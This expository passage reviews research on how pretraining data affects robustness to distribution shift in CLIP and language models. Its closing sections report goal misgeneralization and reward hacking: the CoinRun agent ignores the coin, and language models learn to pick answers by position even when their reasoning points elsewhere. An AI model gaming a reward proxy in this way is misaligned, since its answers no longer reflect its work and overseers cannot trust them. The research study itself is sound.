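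*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists Radford and colleagues' results for a large CLIP model before and after linear probing on ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 70.0 | 77.2 |
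| After linear probing | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 |

Accuracy rose by 9 points on ImageNet and 6 on ImageNet-V2, but fell by 2 to 5 points on the other four test sets. Linear probing leaves the image network unchanged, so these losses come from how the new layer weights the network's features, not from damage to the features themselves. This fits the weaker form of the invariance explanation, in which a web-trained network learns both invariant and spurious features. A classifier trained on ImageNet then uses some features that help on ImageNet but work less well on sketches or unusual viewpoints.

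Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that the benefits of pretraining that survive fine-tuning depend on how the new data differ from the fine-tuning data. A shift is *in-support* if every new input could plausibly have come from the fine-tuning data and only the frequencies change. In their example, 90% of cats in the training pictures are indoors and 90% of dogs are outdoors, and the test pictures reverse this. A shift is *out-of-support* if some new inputs could not plausibly have come from the fine-tuning data, such as night photographs for a model fine-tuned on daytime ones.

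Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

### Why fine-tuning can override pretraining

The rule is based on a theorem about logistic regression, a linear classifier. For inputs *x*, labels *y* of +1 or −1, and weights *w*, training minimises

*L*(*w*) = Σ log(1 + exp(−*y* *w*·*x*)).

The theorem assumes that the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace *W* with fewer dimensions than the input space, so some features don't vary. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum. With a suitable step size, gradient descent from the initial weights *w*₀ then converges to

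*ŵ* = *w*\* + (the part of *w*₀ perpendicular to *W*),

where *w*\* lies in *W* and depends only on the fine-tuning data.

In outline, the proof is that each example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input *x*, so every step lies in *W* and the part of *w*₀ perpendicular to *W* never changes. Within *W*, the loss has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point.

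Suppose a classifier for cows (+1) and camels (−1) has only two features, grass and darkness. Grass is +1 if present and −1 if absent, and it matches the label in 90% of the fine-tuning pictures. Darkness is 0 by day and 1 at night. All the fine-tuning pictures were taken by day, so training never changes the weight on darkness. The best weight on grass is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The table compares a random start with a pretrained model that ignores both features, assuming that cows and camels are equally common. The numbers follow from the theorem and are not published results.

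| Start | Weights on grass and darkness, before → after | Accuracy by day | Accuracy at night | Accuracy by day, if grass agrees 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (0.4, −3) → (2.2, −3) | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Pretrained | (0, 0) → (2.2, 0) | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The randomly initialised model labels every night picture as a camel, while the pretrained model performs as well on night pictures as on daytime ones. However, both models rely on grass equally, because fine-tuning the pretrained model fully restored a reliance that pretraining had completely removed.

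If deep networks behaved like this, pretraining might offer little protection after fine-tuning on biased data, even if the invariance explanation were correct about pretraining. But deep networks need not behave this way, because their features depend on pretraining and change during fine-tuning. The theorem also describes training that runs to convergence. Its loss has no minimum if some linear rule classifies every example correctly, and large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. The case for the rule therefore depends on experiments.

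### Tests of the rule

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the usual trend lines to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. They then measured the effective robustness of 55 models with various kinds of pretraining, all fully fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image–text pairs. On ImageNet-Sketch, some of the pretrained models were far above the trend. On ImageNet-V2, their highest effective robustness was 1.80 points, compared with the roughly 6 points that Fang and colleagues reported for zero-shot CLIP.

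Sketches differ from ImageNet-V2 pictures in many ways, so this contrast alone does not establish the rule. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore built four controlled shifts by altering ImageNet and fine-tuned two pretrained networks, CLIP and AugReg, on each.

| Shift | Training pictures | Test pictures | Type | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | random tint | in-support | close to zero |
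| Class frequencies | 500 classes common, 500 rare | frequencies reversed | in-support | close to zero |
| New tint | no tint | random tint | out-of-support | substantial |
| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support | substantial |

The two tint tests are the most informative pair because they alter the test pictures in the same way. Pretraining helped when tints were new to the model, but not when the fine-tuning data had linked them to classes. Two gentler fine-tuning methods did no better on the in-support shifts. One trained the last layer before the rest of the network, and the other started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier.

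There were two exceptions. When 90% of the training pictures had a tint specific to their class, pretraining gave some effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models learned more from the remaining 10%, whose random tints were rare enough to be close to out-of-support. Pretraining may make a few counterexamples more useful, which matters because real datasets often contain some. Very light fine-tuning, with a low learning rate or few passes through the data, also preserved robustness to the misleading tint. But these models were less accurate on both the original and the shifted data, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider such settings impractical.

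To test the rule on natural shifts, they trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted test set. Its output gives an estimate of how likely a picture *x* is under each distribution:

*p*(*x* in ImageNet) / *p*(*x* in shifted set) = [P(ImageNet | *x*) / P(shifted | *x*)] · [P(shifted) / P(ImageNet)].

Pictures with a ratio below 0.2 went into the out-of-support group. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on this group than on the in-support one, even after adjusting for the difficulty of the pictures. But only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as in-support, so the ImageNet-Sketch comparison uses few in-support pictures.

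On ImageNet-V2, pretraining helped little in either group, although the method classed 8,080 of the 10,000 pictures as out-of-support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these pictures are simply harder, not new in kind. That is plausible, since people can hardly tell the two groups apart, but it means the method doesn't reliably identify where extrapolation is necessary. The rule also covers only where pretraining *can* help. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention an experiment by Salman and colleagues in which pretraining did harm, because a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10.

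"Out-of-support" refers only to the fine-tuning data. Sketches are new relative to ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP's pretraining data contained many of them. The gains on sketches may therefore come from coverage in the pretraining data, so the rule is consistent with both the invariance and coverage explanations. Under either explanation, the rule limits the practical benefit of pretraining, because a user's own fine-tuning data can reintroduce a bias that the web data would have corrected.

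### Correcting the fine-tuning data instead

If pretraining and bias correction repair different failures, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW-WILDS, where a model has to classify satellite images from later years and do well in every region. They fine-tuned a CLIP network to handle the later years. To correct for regional bias, they retrained its last layer with equal total weight on each group (Deep Feature Reweighting). Each step gave some effective robustness, and the two together gave more. They mostly corrected errors on different test images, which supports the idea that they address separate problems.

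Another experiment used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA to recognise blond hair had little effective robustness, measured by worst-group accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 64 pictures from 32 photographs of women. They used an image editor to make a copy of each photograph with blond hair changed to non-blond or the reverse, keeping only the changes to the hair. CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was accurate and much more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on the full dataset.

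The small dataset contained no men, yet the pretrained model generalized to men better than models trained from scratch did. The theorem suggests that fine-tuning may have barely changed how the model used gender because gender did not vary in the 64 pictures, much like darkness in the daytime example. Generalization to men would fail if pretraining had already linked blond hair strongly to women. Models trained from scratch on edited pictures were also robust, but needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy. This suggests that practitioners can rely on pretraining to reduce the variety needed in the fine-tuning data, and focus on removing that data's biases.

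### Which pretraining data help after fine-tuning

If environmental diversity in the pretraining data makes models robust, varying it should change how well they do after fine-tuning. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of diversity on iWildCam-WILDS, where pretraining is known to help. They pretrained standard networks on different datasets, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 wildlife camera pictures, and tested them on pictures from other cameras.

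| Property of the pretraining data | What they varied | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | from 5,000 pictures to all of ImageNet or iNaturalist | large |
| Detail of the labels | 1,000 ImageNet classes merged into as few as 5 | moderate |
| Subject | 600 classes of objects or 400 classes of animals | almost none |
| Image diversity | number of classes; number of subclasses within each class | none |
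| Source | ImageNet, iNaturalist, generated pictures or fractals | small between photographs, large for fractals |

The number of pretraining images mattered most, but surprisingly few were enough to help. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, made models noticeably more robust than training from scratch, while 5,000 images made no difference. With the total fixed at 60,000 or 300,000 images, it didn't matter whether they came from many classes or from fewer classes with more images each, or whether each broad class had 4, 8 or 12 subclasses.

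Models pretrained on objects such as furniture and vehicles were as robust to new wildlife cameras as those pretrained on animals, which is hard to explain by whether the pretraining pictures showed animals. Stray animals in the object pictures are unlikely to be the reason, because only about 1% of the ImageNet pictures in a relabelled sample had both an animal and an object label. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that a varied set of classes helps a network learn useful invariances. This is reasonable, but pictures of objects also cover many backgrounds and lighting conditions, which may be what matters for a new camera.

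The null results on diversity are weaker evidence against the invariance explanation than they appear. Adding dog breeds to a "dog" class makes its pictures more varied but doesn't necessarily change how grass relates to the label. None of the five comparisons varied only the number of environments.

The most direct evidence on web data comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on 15 million image-text pairs from YFCC, 15 million from LAION, or OpenAI's 400 million. All of them fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet. So after fine-tuning on this task, pretraining on hundreds of millions of web images did not give more effective robustness than pretraining on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, although it could still raise accuracy along the line.

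It is uncertain how far this extends beyond wildlife cameras. When Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned on one DomainNet style and tested on another, ImageNet pretraining made no difference to effective robustness for most pairs of styles. The clearest exception was fine-tuning on infographics and testing on sketches. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 removed almost all of that benefit, but had only a slight effect on iWildCam. Most of the DomainNet pairs are out-of-support, so pretraining might help with them under Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule, but the rule does not predict whether it will.

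### Robustness fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data, because comparing only fully fine-tuned models can miss robustness that existed earlier in training. For networks pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet, effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Randomly initialised networks had no significant effective robustness at any stage. The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining datasets, though the study did not vary dataset size and diversity separately.

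Losing effective robustness does not have to mean losing accuracy on shifted data. Andreassen and colleagues found that accuracy on the original and shifted data often rose together while effective robustness fell. Their published trend for ImageNet-V2 is

logit(shifted accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(original accuracy) − 0.4896.

For the CLIP model at the start of this section, the trend predicts ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 64.2% before linear probing and 75.8% after. The actual accuracies were 70.1% and 75.9%, so effective robustness fell from about 6 points to almost zero, while accuracy rose by about 6 points. A user who cares about photographs like those in ImageNet-V2 would still prefer the linear-probed model. But on sketches, the fine-tuned model was less accurate in absolute terms.

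Retaining the ability to classify the pretraining data was not enough to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues tested whether forgetting explains the loss by fine-tuning an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 while continuing to train it on some ImageNet pictures. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, compared with 39% without the extra pictures, but it kept no more effective robustness. This agrees with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem, in which fine-tuning sets the weights on every feature that varies in the new data. Using the pretraining classes as targets and changing the order of easy and hard examples did not preserve effective robustness either.

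Ramanujan and colleagues looked for this fading on iWildCam but found no particular trend during fine-tuning. Pretrained networks stayed close to their own line, which was above the line for models trained from scratch.

### Averaging the weights before and after

Wortsman and colleagues found a remedy that works well on many datasets and takes only a few lines of code. Their method, WiSE-FT, starts with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the zero-shot model's weights from θ₀ to θ₁. It then averages the two sets of weights, one weight at a time:

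θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original.

On the five ImageNet shifts, this raised average accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier fine-tuning methods, and it raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, accuracy was 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, including 3.5 points on FMoW-WILDS and 6.2 on iWildCam-WILDS. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.3 points.

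For a linear classifier, averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their outputs, and this could help when the fine-tuning data are biased. Suppose that shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in the fine-tuning data and grass 90%, independently given the label. Fine-tuning gives shape a weight of 1.1 and grass a weight of 2.2, so the model follows grass when the two features disagree. If the pretrained model had weights of 2 and 0, the averaged model has weights of 1.55 and 1.1, and follows shape. Averaging partly reverses the change that the theorem predicts from fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise expect combining the models to be most valuable when biases in the fine-tuning data cause the failures, because those data had no influence on the zero-shot model.

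Why averaging works for a deep network is less clear, since averaging the weights of two networks usually produces one that is no better than random. Here the fine-tuned network starts from the zero-shot one, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high along the straight line between them, though they leave the exact reason open. Averaging also can't remove a bias that both models share. If the zero-shot model relies on snow to recognise polar bears, as CounterAnimal suggests, averaging preserves some of that reliance.

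Later work has extended the method. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combines it with fine-tuning on partly masked images and reports better accuracy on shifted data than ordinary fine-tuning guided by the averaged model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the averaging to language models to keep the variety of answers they give early in fine-tuning.

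Changing fewer weights is a less dependable remedy. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning methods on six domains. Robustness to other domains was lowest for linear probing (61%) and highest for full fine-tuning (73%). Models fine-tuned on photographs, the domain closest to the pretraining data, were less robust (64%) than those fine-tuned on infographics (73%) or doodles (72%). Perhaps photographs added little to what pretraining had covered, while the other domains introduced a second style. Keeping the pretrained features fixed may also be a handicap when the new task needs something that pretraining didn't supply.

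### Features that mixed pretraining leaves out

The remedies above assume that the pretrained network contains the features a new task needs. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that training on a mixture of tasks can leave out some of these features, even if the mixture includes the target task and the data are unlimited.

Their counterexample has two features, φ₁ and φ₂. Positive examples lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the positive points from the negative ones, so the best linear classifier for the mixture misclassifies the point with the least weight. If that point is (−1, 0), a rule using φ₁ alone classifies the other three correctly. A network that keeps only the features this rule uses will then drop φ₂.

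Now suppose the target task contains both positive points but only the negative one at (0, 1). A linear classifier can separate them perfectly with φ₂ but not with φ₁ alone, because in φ₁ the negative example lies between the two positive ones. Training a new last layer on any amount of target data does not recover the missing feature. The example assumes that the network learns as few features as possible, which Yang and colleagues describe as a tendency of gradient descent with large steps and of common regularisation methods.

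They also prove that a feature correlated with the label in any part of a mixture remains correlated in almost every mixture, because the covariances cancel only at exact proportions. Mixing web sources alone will therefore rarely make a spurious cue completely uninformative, which agrees with the earlier arithmetic on counterexamples.

Yang and colleagues take their evidence on real networks from earlier results on pictures that pair a digit with a clothing item or a small photograph. In the biased training data, the digit was 99% correlated with the label. Retraining the last layer on balanced data gave 94% accuracy for clothing and 81% for photographs, compared with 97% and 90% for networks trained on balanced data from the start. Biased pretraining had therefore preserved most, but not all, of the useful information.

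Their own experiment compares one ResNet-50 with several others, each trained separately on ImageNet for less time. They joined the features of the separate networks and trained a linear classifier on them for each new dataset.

| Networks | Total training steps | ImageNet (%) | iNaturalist (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 78.5 | 40.4 | 74.2 |
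| 4 | 400,000 | 78.3 | 42.9 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 400,000 | 77.8 | 46.2 | 77.1 |

The joined networks were no better on ImageNet but much better on the new datasets. Size alone does not seem to explain this, since in an earlier experiment a single network with as many parameters as four ResNet-50s scored 37.3% on iNaturalist, while four joined networks scored 46.6%. The networks appear to have learned somewhat different features, which were interchangeable on ImageNet but not on the new datasets.

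This makes it less certain that varied data lead a network to keep invariant features and lose spurious ones. Yang and colleagues argue that a network drops a feature when others already reduce the training error, whether or not it is invariant. They call their results an early step, and their experiments use networks pretrained on labelled images, not CLIP models trained on web data. Setlur and colleagues' result on Waterbirds is a reason to be more optimistic about CLIP, because training a new last layer on its fixed features was enough to do well on the worst group.

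## Evidence from language models and the question of learned goals

Language models train on web text with no labels for its sources, so the claim about web data should apply to them as well as to CLIP. Before CLIP, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, such as short reviews by film critics and long ones by amateurs. Networks of the BERT family, which are pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, usually lost much less accuracy than older networks. In a test of judging how similar two sentences are, an older recurrent network's performance fell by over 35% when the source of the sentences changed. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining text, did slightly better on the new source than on the original one.

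Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that diverse pretraining data was part of the reason pretrained networks were more robust than older ones. Their evidence was that RoBERTa was more robust than BERT, but RoBERTa's training data was larger as well as more varied. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, since some of the older networks used word vectors built from about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT trained on roughly 3 billion. However, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, found pretrained networks less robust than older ones when part of the data was noisy.

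Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, examined a misleading cue in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, the usual training set, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually does follow. The HANS test set includes pairs where it does not, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". A BERT network trained from scratch scored 49.9% on HANS, about chance, while pretrained BERT scored 62.5% and the largest RoBERTa 77.1%.

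But MNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 exceptions to the word-overlap cue, in which the second sentence uses only words from the first and still does not follow. When Tu and colleagues removed enough of the pairs that went against the cue, most pretrained models fell to near chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did no harm. Pretraining on varied text had helped the networks learn more from a few exceptions, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues later suggested for tinted images, but it had not made them ignore word overlap.

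A model needs more exceptions when they are harder. On a similar test with paraphrases, which had longer and more complex sentences, RoBERTa's smaller version scored 42.6% and the untrained BERT network 40.6%, with 247 exceptions in the training data. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on examples from the two tests, every model soon reached 100% on HANS, but nearly 12,000 examples from the paraphrase test raised accuracy on it only to around 90%.

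*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) repeated the scatter-plot comparison for text, with over 350 models and 16 sets of questions. Fully fine-tuned models followed one trend whatever their architecture or size. Models that answered zero-shot, or from a few examples in the prompt, were well above it. As with CLIP, fine-tuning reduced this advantage. The effective robustness of GPT-style models fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Awadalla and colleagues did not control the pretraining text, so the comparison can't show what its diversity contributed.

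### Pretraining data and loss on other text

The closest counterpart to Fang and colleagues' experiments on CLIP is by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They measured *loss*, which is low when a model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next. For the test tasks, such as exam questions, they measured the loss on the correct answer only. Plotting a model's loss on one dataset against its loss on another gives a curve, and *loss-to-loss scaling* is the finding that this curve has a regular form:

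*L*ᵧ ≈ *K* (*L*ₓ − *E*ₓ)^κ + *E*ᵧ.

Here *L*ₓ and *L*ᵧ are the same model's losses on the two datasets, *E*ₓ and *E*ᵧ are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus can reach, and *K* and κ are fitted parameters. More training moves a model along its curve towards lower losses. A change that moves the whole curve alters how well progress on one dataset carries over to the other, much as a change in effective robustness does for images.

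The study used more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training) and varied one factor at a time. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curves substantially. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design, had little effect, as did most changes of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Changing the model size, the length of text the model processes at once, or the learning rate and its schedule made almost no difference.

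The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. Lower losses are better. MMLU consists of exam questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Pretraining corpus | Architecture | Average loss on general text | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
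| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.70 |

The two Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, have the same average loss on general text, but their average test losses differ by 0.74. Changing the architecture but not the corpus changes the average test loss by at most 0.16. This is strong evidence that the finding about CLIP's training data extends to text, at least for models of this size and this kind of loss.

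The differences between tests fit the coverage explanation. FineWeb-Edu is web text filtered for educational value, and its advantage is largest on exam questions. C4, a more general sample of the web, gives slightly lower losses on tests about everyday scenes. As with Nguyen and colleagues' image collections, no corpus is best on every test, and each seems to help most on tests that resemble it.

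These losses are weak evidence about whether models rely on spurious features. None of the tests reverses a known cue, so a model could rely on word overlap and still have a low loss wherever overlap is a good guide. The loss also leaves out the probabilities of wrong answers, so it can fall even when the model gives a tempting wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. Mamba never did better than chance on one set of science questions, although its loss there followed the usual curve. Direct tests of cues in text are less encouraging, since Setlur and colleagues found that larger language models did not close the gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

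### Using the context to identify the source

Varied sources could also help in a way that neither explanation describes. A model might keep a spurious feature, infer the source from the surrounding text, and use the feature in the way that suits that source. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) propose in *Context is Environment* that language models may already do something like this when they adapt to a prompt.

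The coloured digits show why it might pay. Suppose that shape agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere, and colour 85% of the time in four fifths of the sources and 10% in the rest. A pooled model that sees one digit at a time follows shape and scores 75%. Now let it see other digits from the same source, without labels. Shape and colour agree with each other in 67.5% of the digits from an ordinary source but only 30% from a reversed one, so a moderate number of digits reveals which kind of source it is. The model can then follow colour in the ordinary sources and do the opposite in the reversed ones, for accuracies of 85% and 90%. (These figures are simple arithmetic, not published results.)

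Training to minimise average loss therefore favours adapting the use of the feature to each source over dropping it, whenever the context identifies the source. In a language model with enough capacity, such training would favour keeping the web's spurious features, along with information about where each one holds. The invariance explanation predicts nearly the opposite, although the two outcomes would look alike on a test set whose sources the model can recognise.

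Gupta and colleagues trained such a model for images by feeding a transformer sequences of pictures from one environment, so that each prediction could draw on the earlier pictures but not their labels. They prove that, if a long enough context reveals the relevant facts about the environment, the model's loss falls to that of the best predictor for that environment. The table shows average accuracy in new environments, in percent. "Mixed" means the training sequences combined pictures from all environments.

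| Dataset | Environments | Pooled training | No context at test | 100 context pictures | 100 context pictures, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | writers | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 80.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | angles | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
| Camelyon17 | hospitals | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | types of image damage | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

Only the handwriting results clearly show adaptation. Accuracy on handwriting rose by 9 points when the model had context, and most of that gain disappeared when the training sequences mixed writers. On tumours, the model did just as well without context at test time, so it must have learned better features during training. Giving the pooled model the same transformer did not produce this gain.

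Keeping each source's examples together therefore matters for some tasks. CLIP's training shuffles single image–caption pairs from all over the web, so images from the same source are not grouped together. Text corpora preserve more of this structure because the words of a document stay in order, and a document usually has one author, style and topic. Language models may thus get partial environment information that CLIP does not.

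For a model to adapt, its training data must also cover the relevant kinds of source, not just individual examples. If colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time in every training source, the model gets no training in what to do when shape and colour mostly disagree. Gupta and colleagues' guarantee for new environments holds, in a simplified model, only when the new environment is closer to a training environment than to a copy of a training environment with its labels swapped. They also warn that a model could "zoom in" on harmful spurious correlations that predict well in some contexts.

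### Prediction and intervention

A model that adapts to the source of its data can predict more accurately, but decisions based on its predictions may still be wrong. Some alignment researchers argue that this limits what scaling can achieve, because a model that predicts well may be *causally confused* (wrong about what causes what), and more data of the same kind will not correct the confusion.

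In a hypothetical example, doctors give a drug to 80% of patients with a severe illness and 20% of those with a mild one. It lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. The records show treatment and outcome but not severity. Two hospitals of equal size differ only in their share of severe cases.

| | Deaths among treated patients | Deaths among untreated patients | Deaths if all were treated | Deaths if none were treated |
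|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, 50% severe | 33% | 18% | 22.5% | 30% |
| Hospital B, 10% severe | 16% | 11% | 8.5% | 14% |
| Both, pooled | 27% | 14% | 15.5% | 22% |

A pooled model predicts a 27% death rate for treated patients, which is wrong for both hospitals even though it was trained on data from both. Adding more records from either hospital only shifts the average. A model that could identify the hospital from context would correctly predict 33% for one and 16% for the other. But it would still associate treatment with death, and a hospital that used it to choose treatments would withhold a drug that saves lives.

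The argument depends on four premises:

1. Some causes are missing from the training data, so a perfect causal model can't simply emerge from driving the error to zero.
2. Pretraining minimises prediction error on a fixed dataset, and so uses any correlation that lowers it.
3. People will use the resulting models to act, and the actions will create situations unlike those in the data.
4. Later training will not repair the confusion well enough.

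The first two are plausible for web text, and ZIN's counterexample shows why more of the same data can't always determine which relation is stable. But a large corpus contains much more than a table of treatments and outcomes. A patient's notes may mention symptoms that indicate severity, and a deep network can learn to infer a hidden variable from such details. Diverse data helps here if it records more of the relevant causes, rather than just covering more hospitals.

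A stronger reply is that text describes interventions. The web contains reports of randomised trials, explanations of why correlation is not causation, and many statements about what causes what. People learn most of their science this way, without running the experiments. A language model could similarly learn from a trial report that the drug saves lives, even though the hospital records suggest otherwise. I find this convincing for questions that people have already studied and written about. It's weaker for new situations that no report covers, including those that a model's own actions create.

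A model may also state a causal fact but not act on it. For example, it might summarise the trial correctly when asked, but rely on the correlation when it predicts outcomes from records. The fourth premise, about later training, is therefore the most important and the least certain. Continued training on the results of a model's own actions would provide interventional data, but it may come too late if conditions change quickly.

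### From features to goals

Even if pretraining gives a model an accurate concept of what its developers want, the model must still come to pursue it. *Reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good outcomes, usually covers far fewer situations than pretraining, and several goals may earn the same reward in all of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a theorem that an agent which is robustly capable in an environment must have learned the environment's true causal dynamics, but notes that training can still leave the agent's goal ambiguous. Better knowledge of causes would then make the agent more effective at pursuing whichever goal it learned.

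The best-known example of goal misgeneralization is an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded the agent only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ran past the coin to the end. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a crude program that cycled through moves to the right got it in 55.50%.

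The agent had trained on a very wide variety of program-generated levels. That variety helped it handle new obstacles but gave it no evidence that the coin mattered, because running right earned the reward in every level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

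The distinction between variety and counterexamples applies here too. In the coloured digits, shape was less reliable than colour, so changing the best rule took about 13% reversed data. Here, going to the coin always earns the reward, so even rare exceptions count against running right. But rare exceptions aren't always enough. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped using location as a proxy.

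### Does pretraining change which goal a model learns?

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which started from scratch with no concept of coins, a pretrained language model already has concepts of the intended task, which might make it more likely to learn the intended goal. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of policies, with reinforcement learning shifting weight towards those that earn higher rewards. If two policies earn equal rewards throughout training, this reweighting leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, so pretraining could determine which one dominates.

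In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a close analogue of CoinRun on language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and rewarded correct answers, but the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models with the options in random order. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, and its score fell from 82% to 31%. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A 99% of the time, while the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

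The models retained at least some of their mathematical ability. In the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, a second language model judged that in about two thirds of the test items the reasoning supported the correct answer but the selected option was wrong. The habit of choosing by position also spread to unrelated questions. Reward training therefore tied the choice of answer to its position even though a concept from pretraining was available. Mishra and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, so the larger Qwen2.5 models could have resisted because of their size, their data or something else.

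In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the documents used in *midtraining*, a stage that continues pretraining. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted in the test, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Earlier training documents can therefore determine which motive a model acts on when later examples are consistent with both.

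The effect was fragile. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut charter-following from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other group from 92% to 46%. The ambiguous examples don't favour either motive, so the 164 are the only later evidence about which one is right, which makes the result less surprising than Baines and colleagues suggest. If each of them tripled the odds of profit-seeking relative to charter-following, 13 would cancel a million-to-one prior preference for charter-following. Fine-tuning is not exact probabilistic updating, but the arithmetic suggests why a small share of the examples can outweigh a very large amount of earlier training text.

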